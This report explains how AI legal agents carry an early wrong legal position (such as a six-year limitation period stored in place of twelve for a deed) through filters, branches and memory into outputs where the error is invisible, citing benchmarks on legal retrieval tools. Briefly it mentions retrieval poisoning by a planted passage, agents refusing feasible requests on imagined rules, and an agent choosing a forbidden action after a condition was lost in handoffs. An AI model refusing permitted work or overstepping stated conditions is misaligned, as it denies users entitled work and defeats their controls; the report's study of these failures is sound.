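# Early retrieval errors in multi-step AI agents: how a wrong legal position is carried forward and disappears from the final output

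## What the error is, and a worked example

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling software tools and using each result to choose the next step. Lawyers have begun to use agents to read a client's file, look up the law, work out what the client can claim and draft the letter. Early on, the agent often has to settle a legal position, a statement of what the law is on a point for a given jurisdiction, date and type of case. For example, it may look up how long a creditor has to sue, write down the answer and never return to the question.

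If the agent's early legal answer is wrong, the document will be wrong even if the rest of the work is flawless. The document may also give no hint of the rule behind it. A demand letter, for example, doesn't have to discuss a deadline that the debtor hasn't raised, so reading the letter may not reveal the mistake.

### From instruction to draft

Suppose a solicitor asks an agent to recover a debt. The agent first plans the work by splitting it into smaller jobs, such as finding the contract, finding the deadline for suing and calculating the sum owed. To search a legislation database, for instance, the model writes a tool call, which is a short structured request that names a program and supplies its inputs. The software around the model then runs the program. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the "harness". It also builds the model's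 input, keeps track of state and schedules checks.

Legal agents rely heavily on retrieval-augmented generation. The harness fetches passages from an outside source and adds them to the model's input before the model writes, so the answer can draw on those passages as well as on the model's training. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, presents this as a remedy for invented and outdated law. All the text in front of the model at a given step (the instruction, the retrieved passages, earlier results) is its context. Stored state is what the system keeps from one step to the next, whether in the context, in a file or in a separate memory. A stored value becomes a parameter once later steps use it as an input without reopening the question behind it. The survey credits memory with keeping legal reasoning consistent over the life of a case. That may be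 true, but an agent will apply a wrong rule in memory just as consistently as a right one.

Once it has the law and the facts, the agent decides what to claim, drafts the document and passes it to a person for review. One execution of the task, from instruction to final output, is a run. The full sequence of decisions, tool calls, results and messages in a run is its trajectory, which some researchers call a trace. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes each new action as a draw from a policy that takes the goal and the trace so far as inputs. This description does not distinguish true entries in the trace from false ones, so a wrong result from the second step affects the tenth in the same way as a right one would.

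The reviewer usually sees only the final output. Dennis Kennedy, who writes on legal technology, gives the example of a contract request that passes through automated intake, classification, template retrieval, drafting and routing. The draft looks fine, but the agreement goes out with the wrong liability cap (the most one party can owe the other). Kennedy looks for the cause at the handoffs, where one step or agent passes its result to the next.

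### Fault, error and failure

In ordinary speech, "error" can mean the cause of a mistake, the wrong belief that follows or the bad result at the end. Engineers who study dependable computing use a separate term for each. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so identifying one takes judgement.

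Under these definitions, an error can exist without causing a failure. Avižienis and colleagues divide a system's state into an external part that the user can perceive and an internal part that the user cannot, and they stress that many errors never reach the external part. A later step may overwrite the wrong value, or the value may never be needed. An undetected error is called latent, and a fault that has not yet produced an error is called dormant. Paul Walker, in *Governing agentic AI in legal practice*, warns that one superseded clause in a firm's bank of precedents can spread errors across dozens of matters if an agent relies on it. In these terms, the clause is a dormant fault, and each retrieval can produce a new error in a different file.

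The terms also apply at more than one scale. When a search tool returns the wrong section of a statute, the tool has failed, because its output is wrong. The run as a whole now contains an error but has not yet failed, and there is still time to remove the error.

Agents do correct many of their own errors. Duan and colleagues collected 1,259 traces of agents working in web browsers and desktop applications and marked 1,403 errors in them. The agents recovered from 725, slightly more than half, without outside help. In one trace, the agent had to enter a departure airport on an airline's site but selected the browser's address bar by mistake and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later. An early error therefore doesn't always ruin a run. But none of these tasks was legal research, and the airport error changed what was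 on the screen, whereas a wrong deadline, once stored, changes nothing that the agent is likely to look at.

An error that survives and feeds later steps is a carried error. Wang and colleagues, who restate the three terms for language-model agents, explain why conventional checks have trouble catching carried errors. Integrity checks confirm that a stored value has not been corrupted since the system saved it. But a perfectly preserved value may still be false, because its truth depends on its source and meaning. A stored 6, for example, can be a valid, uncorrupted integer and still be the wrong number of years under the law.

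### Ten instalments under a deed

In a hypothetical example governed by English law, a company sold its printing business under a contract executed as a deed, a document that the parties sign with extra formalities such as a witness. The buyer promised ten separate instalments of £40,000, one due each 1 March from 2016 to 2025, and has paid none of them. The debt is unsecured, meaning that no mortgage or other collateral secures it. On 1 December 2026 the seller's solicitor asks an agent to assess the claim and draft a letter demanding payment.

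English law bars most claims after a fixed number of years, called the limitation period. For an action "founded on simple contract", section 5 of the *Limitation Act 1980* allows six years from the date the right to sue arose. For an action on a "specialty", section 8 allows twelve years, unless another provision of the Act sets a shorter period. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, states in a report available on BAILII, a free online law library, that section 8 covers a contract executed as a deed, and this point is settled. The Act's official contents page, up to date to 10 July 2026, still lists both sections. The seller therefore has twelve years to sue for each instalment.

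Under sections 29 and 30 of the *Limitation Act 1980*, a part payment or a signed written acknowledgement of the debt restarts the limitation period if it has not already ended. The buyer has given neither, and the case involves no fraud or concealment.

An agent might miss the right section because the file describes the debt as unsecured, so the agent searches for the limitation period for an unsecured contract debt. Reputable sources would lead it to six years. An article from Gough Square Chambers (2018), a set of barristers, pairs unsecured loans with section 5 and secured loans with section 8. The advice service Business Debtline says that unsecured credit debts, such as credit cards and personal loans, are often called "simple contract debts" when people apply the Act. Neither source discusses the sale of a business by deed. "Unsecured" means that the debt has no collateral, but whether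 the seller has six or twelve years depends on how the parties executed the contract.

The run then goes as follows.

1. **Retrieve.** The agent's search returns section 5 and its six-year period. This is the origin step, the earliest step at which the run departs from what is correct in a way that leads to the failure.
2. **Store.** The agent writes "limitation period: 6" in its working notes. The section number and the words "simple contract" do not go with it.
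3. **Filter.** Counting back six years from 1 December 2026, the agent reaches 1 December 2020. It drops the five instalments due from 2016 to 2020 and keeps the five due from 2021 to 2025.
4. **Add.** Five instalments of £40,000 make £200,000.
5. **Set a floor.** The solicitor has told the agent to treat 70% of the recoverable sum as the lowest acceptable settlement. The agent records £140,000.
6. **Draft.** The agent writes a letter that lists the five instalments and demands £200,000.

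If L is the stored number of years, the sum demanded is £40,000 multiplied by the number of instalments that fell due within the L years before 1 December 2026, and the floor is 0.7 times that sum. The agent applies both rules correctly, and the only error is the value of L.

| | L = 6 (section 5, wrong) | L = 12 (section 8, correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | 1 December 2020 | 1 December 2014 |
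| Instalments kept | 5, due 2021 to 2025 | 10, due 2016 to 2025 |
| Sum demanded | £200,000 | £400,000 |
| Settlement floor | £140,000 | £280,000 |

The letter's arithmetic is correct, and its dates and amounts match the deed. The word "limitation" does not appear in it. The letter also omits the floor, because no sensible creditor discloses one, but the floor stays on file and is used to judge later offers. Suppose the buyer offers £150,000 to settle everything. That is £10,000 above the stored floor but £130,000 below the correct one. If the seller accepts, it is bound by a settlement based on a mistaken look-up.

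In engineers' terms, the error is the stored 6, and the failure is the delivery of a letter that claims half of what the buyer owes. Investigators could disagree about the fault. One might blame the search query, which left out the deed, while another might blame the lack of a step comparing section 5 with the contract. Both could be right, and each fault would need a different repair.

A wrong limitation period can still produce a letter with the correct total, so a correct total is weak evidence that the rule behind it is correct. With L = 11, the cut-off falls on 1 December 2015, all ten instalments are still recoverable and the total is correct at £400,000, although English law has no eleven-year period for deeds. With L = 6, the total would also have been correct if the instalments had begun in 2021, because the five remaining payments come to £200,000 under either section.

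*LawThinker* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same pattern from Chinese law. The question is whether a man can reclaim child support after discovering that he is not the father. A model that reasons directly picks Article 985 of the Civil Code because its wording matches "unjust enrichment", builds a coherent explanation on it and answers yes. The answer is right, but Article 985 does not apply; the proper ground is Article 122. Yang and colleagues chose this single example to motivate the system they built, so it shows that the pattern occurs but not how often. Unlike in the deed case, the wrong article appears in the answer, where a reviewing lawyer can see it.

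*Parthenon Law* (2026) offers indirect evidence of how often such errors occur. Its audit of 1,251 scored runs by a legal agent sorted graders' explanations into classes of error. Five classes dominated in every practice area, including errors in using legal rules and mistakes in numbers or dates. A grader who had only the seller's letter and the correct total might well classify this case as a numerical error, even though the agent's arithmetic was correct. The counts therefore show that legal agents misapply rules often enough to matter, but not how many wrong figures resulted from wrong rules.

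### Invented citations and crashed tools

The best-known failure of AI in legal work is the fabricated authority, as in *Mata v. Avianca*. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) models its example of a brief, which also concerns limitation, on that case. A fabricated case stays visible in the document, so a reader can look it up and find that it does not exist. The seller's letter contains no citation to look up. Even if the agent had cited section 5, the citation would have passed a check, because the section is real and the agent reported its contents accurately.

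A crashed tool is a different kind of failure. If the legislation database had been offline, the search would have returned an error message, and the agent could have tried again or stopped. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure signalled when the system detects it and warns the user, and unsignalled otherwise. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers injected faults into agents' tools. The agents flagged an explicit error in 91% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 59%. The second figure may not apply to the deed error, because it comes from general agent tasks and six years is an especially plausible wrong value, being the correct period for an ordinary English contract. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) describes a similar error, in which a flawed database query omits the date filter and returns, without warning, a well-formed result that is legally out of date.

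The same harm can follow when retrieval succeeds. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) singles out the case where an agent's summary contradicts the document it has just retrieved, and argues that such a summary corrupts all later reasoning without leaving a detectable trace. If the seller's agent had found section 8 but written "6" in its notes, the filter, the sum, the floor and the letter would have been identical. The origin step would have been storage instead of retrieval, and only the trajectory would show the difference.

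## How retrieval returns a wrong legal position

Retrieval begins when the user or the agent writes a query. A search program compares the query with an index, a prepared store of passages, and ranks the passages by how well they match. The system then selects a few of them, and the model summarises them. An error at any of these steps can produce a wrong legal position, even when the authority is real. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) stresses the importance of the first search, because legal AI systems still produce a good deal of false content when it fails.

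Outsiders usually can't tell which operation went wrong, because vendors of commercial research tools publish few technical details. For many of the examples below, the point of failure is an inference from the answer and the source it cited.

### Query and index

In the printing-business example, the agent's query mentioned an unsecured debt but not the deed, so the search program couldn't use the deed to find results.

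A product's design can force the same omission. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial tools that survey the law of all fifty American states. The Lexis+ AI tool accepted queries of up to 5,000 characters, but Westlaw's accepted only 300, so the researchers had to cut most of the context they gave the other systems.

A search query can also omit the jurisdiction and date. *L-MARS* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) presents a legal research system in which several agents divide the work. According to the paper, the first agent turns the user's question into a structured query with a jurisdiction and a range of dates. However, the code in the appendix passes the question on unchanged and has no field for jurisdiction or dates, so the first search includes a state or year only if the user mentioned it.

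Sometimes the query contains a mistake. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge, which has little in common with the question except the name "Luther". But when asked about the six-year time limit for certain claims under the False Claims Act, the tool identified the question's mistaken premise and cited the amended statute.

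A query can find only what is in the index. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, searched only the company's own practice articles. In tests by Magesh and colleagues, it gave incomplete answers to 62% of questions, meaning that it refused to answer or gave no supporting sources. A lawyer can see that such an answer is incomplete, but it is harder to notice that a search has returned a general rule without its exception. Yuan and Wang's system, for instance, cuts the user's own documents into overlapping windows of 500 characters. A rule and an exception several paragraphs later would fall in different windows, so a search could return the rule without the exception.

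Some systems convert legal text into a graph of short statements, such as "contract claim, expires after, six years". *AI-Voyager* (2026) warns that this conversion can strip out qualifications, and that an index of bills has to track every version because legislators amend and reintroduce bills. STARA, a statutory research tool from Stanford, instead attaches definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each section before the model reads it. It can also use keyword filters to save computing costs, but these sometimes exclude provisions that apply.

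A passage that someone planted in the index would reach the agent's notes the same way as a genuine passage that doesn't apply.

### Why similar wording does not mean valid law

Most retrieval systems rank passages by the similarity of their text to the query. A common method uses embeddings. A model converts the query and every passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so that texts with related meanings receive vectors that point in similar directions. The system then scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

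s(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the query's vector and p is the passage's. The score is 1 when both point in the same direction. Both vectors are computed from words alone, and the formula has no term for which country's law the passage states, when that law was in force or how later courts have treated it. An opinion therefore gets the same score the day before and the day after a higher court overrules it.

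The opposite problem is that an authority can govern a case without resembling it. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) gives the example of *Donoghue v Stevenson*, in which a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer that contained a decomposed snail. Courts around the world cite the case for points of law unrelated to snails or ginger beer.

Retrieval can also confuse legal terms that sound alike. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* describes an example from tests by Magesh and colleagues, in which Lexis+ AI answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine" from a source on moral turpitude. The doctrine concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, while moral turpitude is an unrelated legal term. Similarly, in the child-support example from Chinese law, the wrong article matched the words "unjust enrichment".

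*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that earlier legal AI invented citations, whereas systems with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date for the question or lack the surrounding provisions. *Deterministic Legal Agents* lists what a correct answer may depend on besides similarity to the query: whether the provision was valid on a given date, whether the legislature had amended or repealed it, which event produced its present wording, and which larger part of the statute sets its scope. A search system needs separate data for each of these.

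Better embeddings would still help, because current ones often miss relevant text. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with New Jersey's public defender office and tested eight existing retrieval models on 170 queries from experienced defenders. The best model placed only 37% of the relevant paragraphs among its first five results. Further training on existing legal search datasets made the results worse, apparently because those datasets contain few queries like a working lawyer's.

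### Passages, holdings and summaries

After ranking, the system usually gives the model only the top few passages, sometimes only a snippet of each. Yuan and Wang trace two wrong answers by L-MARS to this step. One question asked for the exact date when American securities trades began to settle one business day after the trade. The search found documents about the change, but the snippets lacked the sentence with the date. The other question concerned a procedural rule for H-1B work visas, and again the results did not include the specific provision.

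Adding more passages doesn't reliably solve this. In a small test on 50 bar exam questions, Yuan and Wang's system answered 66% correctly with one snippet and 62% with five or ten. This two-question difference is too small to show that extra snippets do harm, but there is no sign that they help.

Court judgments are especially hard to cut into passages. A judgment sets out the facts, the arguments of both sides, the ruling under appeal and finally the holding, which is what the court itself decides. Any of these can read like a statement of law once a search program separates it from the rest. Magesh and colleagues found several answers that confused them:

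- Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that a federal appeals court had found a sentencing statute unconstitutional in *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock*. The defendant had argued this, and the court rejected the argument.
- The same tool attributed to the Supreme Court of Alaska a limit on damages for emotional harm. A trial court had imposed the limit, and the Supreme Court reversed it.
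- Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*. In that case the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down.

Statutes are similarly difficult because an exception may appear far from the rule or use terms defined in another section. Afane and colleagues found that systems misread exceptions, confused related legal concepts and missed relevant provisions. One of their questions asked whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps by deducting them from unemployment benefits. For Alaska, STARA correctly found no such power, but Westlaw's tool answered yes and cited unrelated sections.

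The final summary can be wrong even when the model has the right passage. When asked about *Robers v. United States*, Westlaw's tool stated that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money. The Supreme Court had held the opposite. Magesh and colleagues suggest a possible cause of such errors: a model may have been trained on far more text about a general rule than about a special one, and may follow that training instead of the retrieved passage. If they are right, an agent could retrieve the special rule for deeds and still write down the general six-year rule.

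### Which version of the law governs

Searching only the latest sources often returns the wrong statutes and precedents, because courts generally apply the law in force when the relevant events took place. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) gives a similar example in which a doctor is accused of negligence. The court must judge the doctor by the medical knowledge available at the time of treatment, but a search limited to the newest sources would hold the doctor to knowledge that nobody had yet.

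*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can choose the right version of the law. It used China's Civil Code, which replaced several older statutes on 1 January 2021. A court deciding a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 may still have to apply the older law. Exceptions include cases where the new code fills a gap in the old law or better protects the parties' rights.

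The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024, half of which applied the older statutes and half the Civil Code. Each model received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and had to name the provisions that governed the case without searching for them. The statutes the court had cited counted as the correct answer. Because of the cost, the main comparison used four random samples of 100 cases from each half.

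The score is the number of provisions that the model named in the right version, divided by the number of provisions that either the court or the model named. If the court applied the old versions of two provisions and the model named one correctly but gave the new version of the other, the score is one half. Extra provisions also lower the score.

All nine models in the main test, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored above 0.70 on cases under the new code and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. Huang and colleagues classified the errors, weighting them so that a case with many provisions didn't count more than a case with one. In 69% to 94% of the weighted errors, depending on the model, the model applied new law where old law governed, and in at most 14% it did the reverse. In the rest, it named no version of the required law.

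The two halves were equal in size, so a surplus of old cases can't explain the imbalance. The exact shares would differ in a real caseload, where most disputes may fall under current law. Newer models did somewhat better in a supplementary test, where GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.41 on old-law cases at its best setting and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.32. Both still scored higher on new-law cases, at around 0.7 with the same settings.

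Ignorance of the law does not seem to be the main cause. When Huang and colleagues showed the models a provision and asked which statute it came from, they answered 88% to 100% correctly. The models also scored above 80% on abstract questions about when the new code applies. Reminding them to consider the timing of events and whether the law applies retroactively often improved their answers. On old-law cases, the reminder raised GPT-5.4's score at medium effort from 0.20 to 0.47. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score at maximum effort only from 0.01 to 0.11, so it isn't a reliable fix.

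The results come from one legal system and one unusually large reform, and they don't measure what happens when a model can search. But an agent with the same preference would probably look for the current code and find it. Huang and colleagues point out that a date filter on the search wouldn't solve the problem alone, because someone first has to decide which event's date to use.

Models also make mistakes when they rely on memory instead of retrieval for figures that change every year. Yuan and Wang wrote 50 multiple-choice questions whose answers required legal information from 2024 to 2026. One was about the 2025 standard deduction, the amount a single American taxpayer can subtract from income before tax is calculated. The correct answer was $15,750, after Congress changed the law. A model reasoning step by step without retrieval recalled the 2024 figure of $14,600, added an estimate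 for inflation and chose $15,350. L-MARS retrieved the current figure from the tax authority and answered correctly.

The step-by-step baseline scored only 30% across the question set, which Yuan and Wang attribute to dollar amounts remembered from earlier tax years. The score depends heavily on the set-up, since GPT-5.4-mini scored 84% in their main test when it answered directly without retrieval. The mechanism still matters for legal agents because an agent that falls back on memory when a search returns nothing useful can write an old amount into its notes, where it looks just like a retrieved one.

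### What a citator adds and misses

Lawyers check whether a case is still good law by using a citator rather than relying on the text of the case. A citator, such as Westlaw's KeyCite, is a service that shows how later courts or legislation have treated an authority. It records whether a later court reversed, overruled or questioned the decision, which the similarity score does not reflect.

Without such a record, searching case law is risky. Stammbach and colleagues considered giving the New Jersey defenders a search over all state and federal cases but decided against it. They cite research which found that appeal courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. A search could return those reversed decisions, and defenders can't rely on outdated or non-binding precedent. Commercial databases mark overturned cases, but finding them automatically from the text is still an unsolved research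 problem.

The team instead built a search over the office's own 2,896 appellate briefs from the past 25 years, 168 internal documents and 351 public directives. Some of the directives and internal documents contain alerts about overturned cases. These alerts reduce the risk of retrieving a wrong legal position, but a brief from 2005 can still rely on a case that a court overruled in 2015. A brief is also one side's argument. An experienced defender will read it that way, but an agent searching the same library would need instructions to do so.

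Access to a citator doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research drew on markers from KeyCite, the platform's record of case histories, yet one of its answers included the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a United States Supreme Court decision on federal law. No state court has that power, and the Nebraska court had not cited the case.

A citator can also give a clean result for an answer that rests on overruled law. When Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, it answered that abortion restrictions had to meet the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which described the *Casey* standard and which no court had overturned. A citator check on *Reynolds* would therefore have missed the problem, which only a check on *Casey*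 would have exposed.

In another example, Lexis+ AI presented a rule from *Arturo D.* as good law. Here too the case it cited for the rule, *People v. Lopez*, was valid, but it had overturned *Arturo D.*

A citator would not flag a problem with the seller's claim, because section 5 is still good law and the agent's mistake was to apply it to a deed. In the Chinese cases, a correct warning that the Civil Code had replaced the old Contract Law could even mislead an agent into dropping the old statute, which still governed the dispute.

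### Error rates of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues made the best-known measurements, and they registered their questions publicly before running the tests. Between March and May 2024, they put 202 questions to three specialised tools: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Depending on the tool, between 17% and 33% of the answers contained a hallucination, which the researchers define as a false statement or a citation that doesn't support the claim. Westlaw's tool had the highest rate and also wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

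This range describes products from 2024. According to LLRX, the researchers did not test LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or the version of Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel released in August 2025. Vendors have since changed both the models and the software around them.

Afane and colleagues more recently and independently tested products from the same two vendors, including a survey function in Protégé. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in US states and compared the answers with a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor.

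| System | Accuracy | Precision (share of "yes" answers that were right) | Recall (share of true "yes" cases found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best standard retrieval system from earlier work | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the official survey | 92% | 94% | 89% |

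The two commercial tools had similar accuracy but failed in different ways. Westlaw's tool reported 596 laws that the official survey did not list, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws that the survey did list. A falsely reported law comes with a citation that someone might open, but an agent that misses a law has no citation to check and may proceed as if the law didn't exist.

The comparison calls for caution, partly because some of the researchers had helped to develop STARA. They also found that the government lawyers had overlooked valid laws, including self-employment programmes or authorising statutes in five states, but they corrected the scoring only for STARA's apparent errors. A full correction might also have improved the commercial tools' scores. The test used yes-or-no questions on one area of law, so its error rates of 36% and 42% don't show that the tools have become worse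 since 2024.

Stammbach and colleagues report a less formal trial of NotebookLM, Google's general-purpose retrieval tool. Defenders submitted 100 queries, and 66% of the answers had problems, including invented or incorrect references, mishandled legal nuance, and incomplete or irrelevant text. An answer could count as a problem merely for being too long, so the 66% doesn't measure how often the tool got the law wrong. Neither trial tested the vendors' current products on the open-ended questions from 2024, so the current error rate for ordinary legal research is unknown.

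### What a check that the citation exists would catch

Checking that each cited authority exists works well against invented cases, but it catches almost none of the errors described above, because those errors start with a real authority.

| Error | Caught by checking that the citation exists? | Caught by a citator? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Yes | Yes, because it has no entry |
| Invented paragraph in a real rule | Only if the check looks for the paragraph itself | No |
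| Overruled case, cited directly | No | Yes, if the citator has recorded the overruling |
| Overruled case, described through a later valid case | No | Only if the check covers the case described |
| Law of the wrong jurisdiction or for the wrong type of contract | No | No |
| Current law applied to facts that older law governs | No | No |
| Missed exception | No | No |
| Party's argument taken for the holding | No | No |
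| Summary that contradicts its source | No | No |

The second row also comes from the tests by Magesh and colleagues. Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of a real rule, Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure.

Yuan and Wang audited L-MARS by splitting its answers to 100 bar exam questions into 621 claims and comparing each claim with its cited source. The source was missing or unreachable for 15 claims (2.4%). For another 336 (54.1%), the source could be opened but did not support the claim. A language model assigned these labels, and a human reviewer often disagreed with it about which pages were reachable, so the 2.4% figure is especially uncertain.

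In another test, a repair step that replaced unreachable links with working ones lowered the share of unreachable citations from 2.4% to 0.9%. The main score for citation quality combines how many citations support their claims with how many claims have such support. It rose from 0.254 to 0.287, a change small enough to be due to chance.

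## How the retrieved position becomes a parameter

After retrieving a passage, an agent usually condenses it into a summary, reduces the summary to a stored value, and passes that value, or something computed from it, to a program. Each conversion makes the legal position easier to use but removes details needed to detect a mistake later.

### From passage to tool argument

Section 11 of the *Limitation Act 1980* gives an injured person in England three years to sue. The period runs from the date the right to sue arose or, if later, the date the person knew key facts, such as that the injury was significant and who caused it. Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a law firm asks an agent which of its old injury enquiries could still become claims. The agent finds the right section and converts it as follows.

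| Form | What the next step receives | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | The text of section 11, with the name of the Act and the date of the version | Nothing yet |
| Summary | "Injury claims in England: three years from injury or later knowledge. Some files don't show when the client was diagnosed." | The section number and version date |
| Field | "limitation_years: 3" | The country, the type of claim, the alternative starting date and the doubt about diagnoses |
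| Tool argument | "injured_on_or_after: 2023-12-01" | The three-year period, and any sign that the date comes from a legal rule |

A man who breathed asbestos dust in 1985 and learned in 2025 that he had mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, would ordinarily have until 2028 to sue. The search in the last row excludes him. Retrieval worked, but the agent left out the deciding condition when it wrote the field.

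Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a program that searches by date needs a date and can't use an explanation. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that such formats record what an agent decided but not how sure it was. An agent that wavered between three years and six stores the same "3" as an agent that had no doubt. They use the term "confidence laundering" for what happens when an uncertain decision is put into a valid format and later components treat it as more reliable than it is.

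Their paper is mainly an argument, but it includes small experiments in which downstream models were less overconfident when they received a signal of the upstream model's uncertainty. Shi and colleagues doubt that a single confidence score would be enough. A score of 70% wouldn't show whether the problem was a missing diagnosis date or the wrong country's law.

A summary can also change what it summarises. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, audited 400 records that AI memory systems had written from long conversations. Even after they searched the earlier conversation for support that the records hadn't cited, roughly a fifth of the records went further than the evidence. One record turned a woman's hope of founding a sports academy into the statement that she was "actively building" it. A legal agent that made the same kind of change could record a deadline as extended when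 a bill had only proposed extending it.

These changes accumulated when a model rewrote its own records. With Google's Gemma model, 8.4% of records had an event's time altered after the first extraction, and 69.7% did by the fourth round of rewriting. The share with an altered status, for example from planned to completed, rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. Liu and Zhao warn that the records also differed between rounds in other ways, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase. But *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports a direct test of the cause with six models, in which most of the loss at handoffs came from summarising earlier summaries. That loss disappeared when the agent wrote each summary from the original record.

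Conditions are especially vulnerable because a summary can mention a condition and still remove its effect. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested this with invented office tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026). In one task, an agent had to send a summary to an outside company, but the security team had not yet approved it. One model call correctly identified the missing approval, another wrote the handoff, and a third chose what to do without seeing the policy. The handoff still mentioned the approval but described it as a formality, and the third call issued a request to send the summary.

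The main experiment covered 1,296 such episodes. When the handoff reproduced the condition directly, it stayed in force every time. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of handoffs no longer presented it as binding, and the final call selected a forbidden action in 31.9% of episodes. The compressed handoffs usually omitted who could lift the condition. Sun and colleagues included pressures such as deadlines in some tests, so their rates don't predict how often an ordinary legal agent would lose a condition or choose a forbidden action.

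### Four ways to reuse a stored answer

The damage from a wrong value depends on what later steps do with it. If they use it in a calculation, they usually leave a figure that a reader can check. For example, English law generally entitles a business to interest at 8% above the Bank of England's base rate when another business pays it late. Suppose an agent stores "interest: 8%" when the base rate is 4%. It then claims £8,000 instead of £12,000 on a £100,000 debt that is a year overdue, which also makes the total and any settlement figure based on it wrong. But the letter making the claim will probably state the rate, and a lawyer who knows the rule can correct it. *Maat* (2026), which proposes checks between agents, gives an insurance example in which a wrong amount leads to a payout with a formal explanation but no basis in the contract.

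A **filter** uses the stored value to decide which items stay in the task. In the injury example, the firm receives a list of people who can still sue. Every name on it may be correct, so a reviewer could check the whole list without finding an error. But the man with mesothelioma is missing, along with everyone else whose illness appeared long after the exposure. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for long data-analysis tasks, counts wrong candidate pools as a form of "cascade error". In such a case, the current step is reasonable given the result it inherited, and correcting that result would probably correct the answer.

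At a **branch**, the agent uses the value to decide whether to pursue a line of inquiry. Employees in England have generally needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, but not if the employer dismissed them for whistleblowing. An agent that stores "two years required" might see that a client worked for fourteen months, record "not eligible" and move on to unpaid holiday without checking why the employer dismissed her.

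Researchers have begun to classify errors of this kind. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, lists "premature closure" among errors of planning and reasoning. In tests of general-purpose agents, *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) identifies some agents that refuse a feasible request because they wrongly infer that the rules forbid it, and others that take the first workable option without listing the alternatives. These categories show that the errors occur, but not how often a wrong legal rule causes them.

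Filters and branches leave the least trace because the draft omits whatever they excluded. A reviewer who still has the original list can compare it with the filtered one, as someone could compare the ten instalments in the deed with the five in the seller's letter. But a closed branch may leave nothing to compare, because the agent never did the research or drafted the argument. A memorandum that explains why the lawyer rejected each possible claim would expose the mistake, but a demand letter or a pleading normally sets out only the claims the client is making.

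### Memory that reaches other matters

The fourth form of reuse is **memory** that outlasts the run. Suppose an agent drafts an employment contract in London, where a court may enforce a reasonable ban on working for competitors, and stores "six-month non-compete acceptable". A colleague later asks the same system for a contract governed by California law, which voids almost all such bans on employees. If the memory doesn't include the jurisdiction, the system can put the clause straight into the new draft.

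Commercial products already carry information between tasks. Harvey (2026), which sells AI tools to lawyers, announced in January that it was developing a memory feature to bring a lawyer's working style, matter context and best practices into every output. After the feature's release, a customer quoted by Harvey said it remembered his role, drafting style, analytical approach and output preferences. None of this information is a rule of law, although a "best practice" may rest on one. An executive at the law firm Mallesons told Lawyers Weekly that staff could record their standards once and apply them "consistently across matters and engagements", which helps only if the standards suit the new matter.

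Thomson Reuters argues that legal memory must be grounded in trusted authority, and notes that some systems record when each fact was true. The company sells competing products, so its argument supports its own business, but the California example shows why a memory needs such details.

Most of the evidence on faulty memories comes from outside law. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memory of a model that answered questions about conversations with images. By the end of the conversation, 80% of the altered values were still in memory. The alterations raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. The test covered only 20 scenes and one model.

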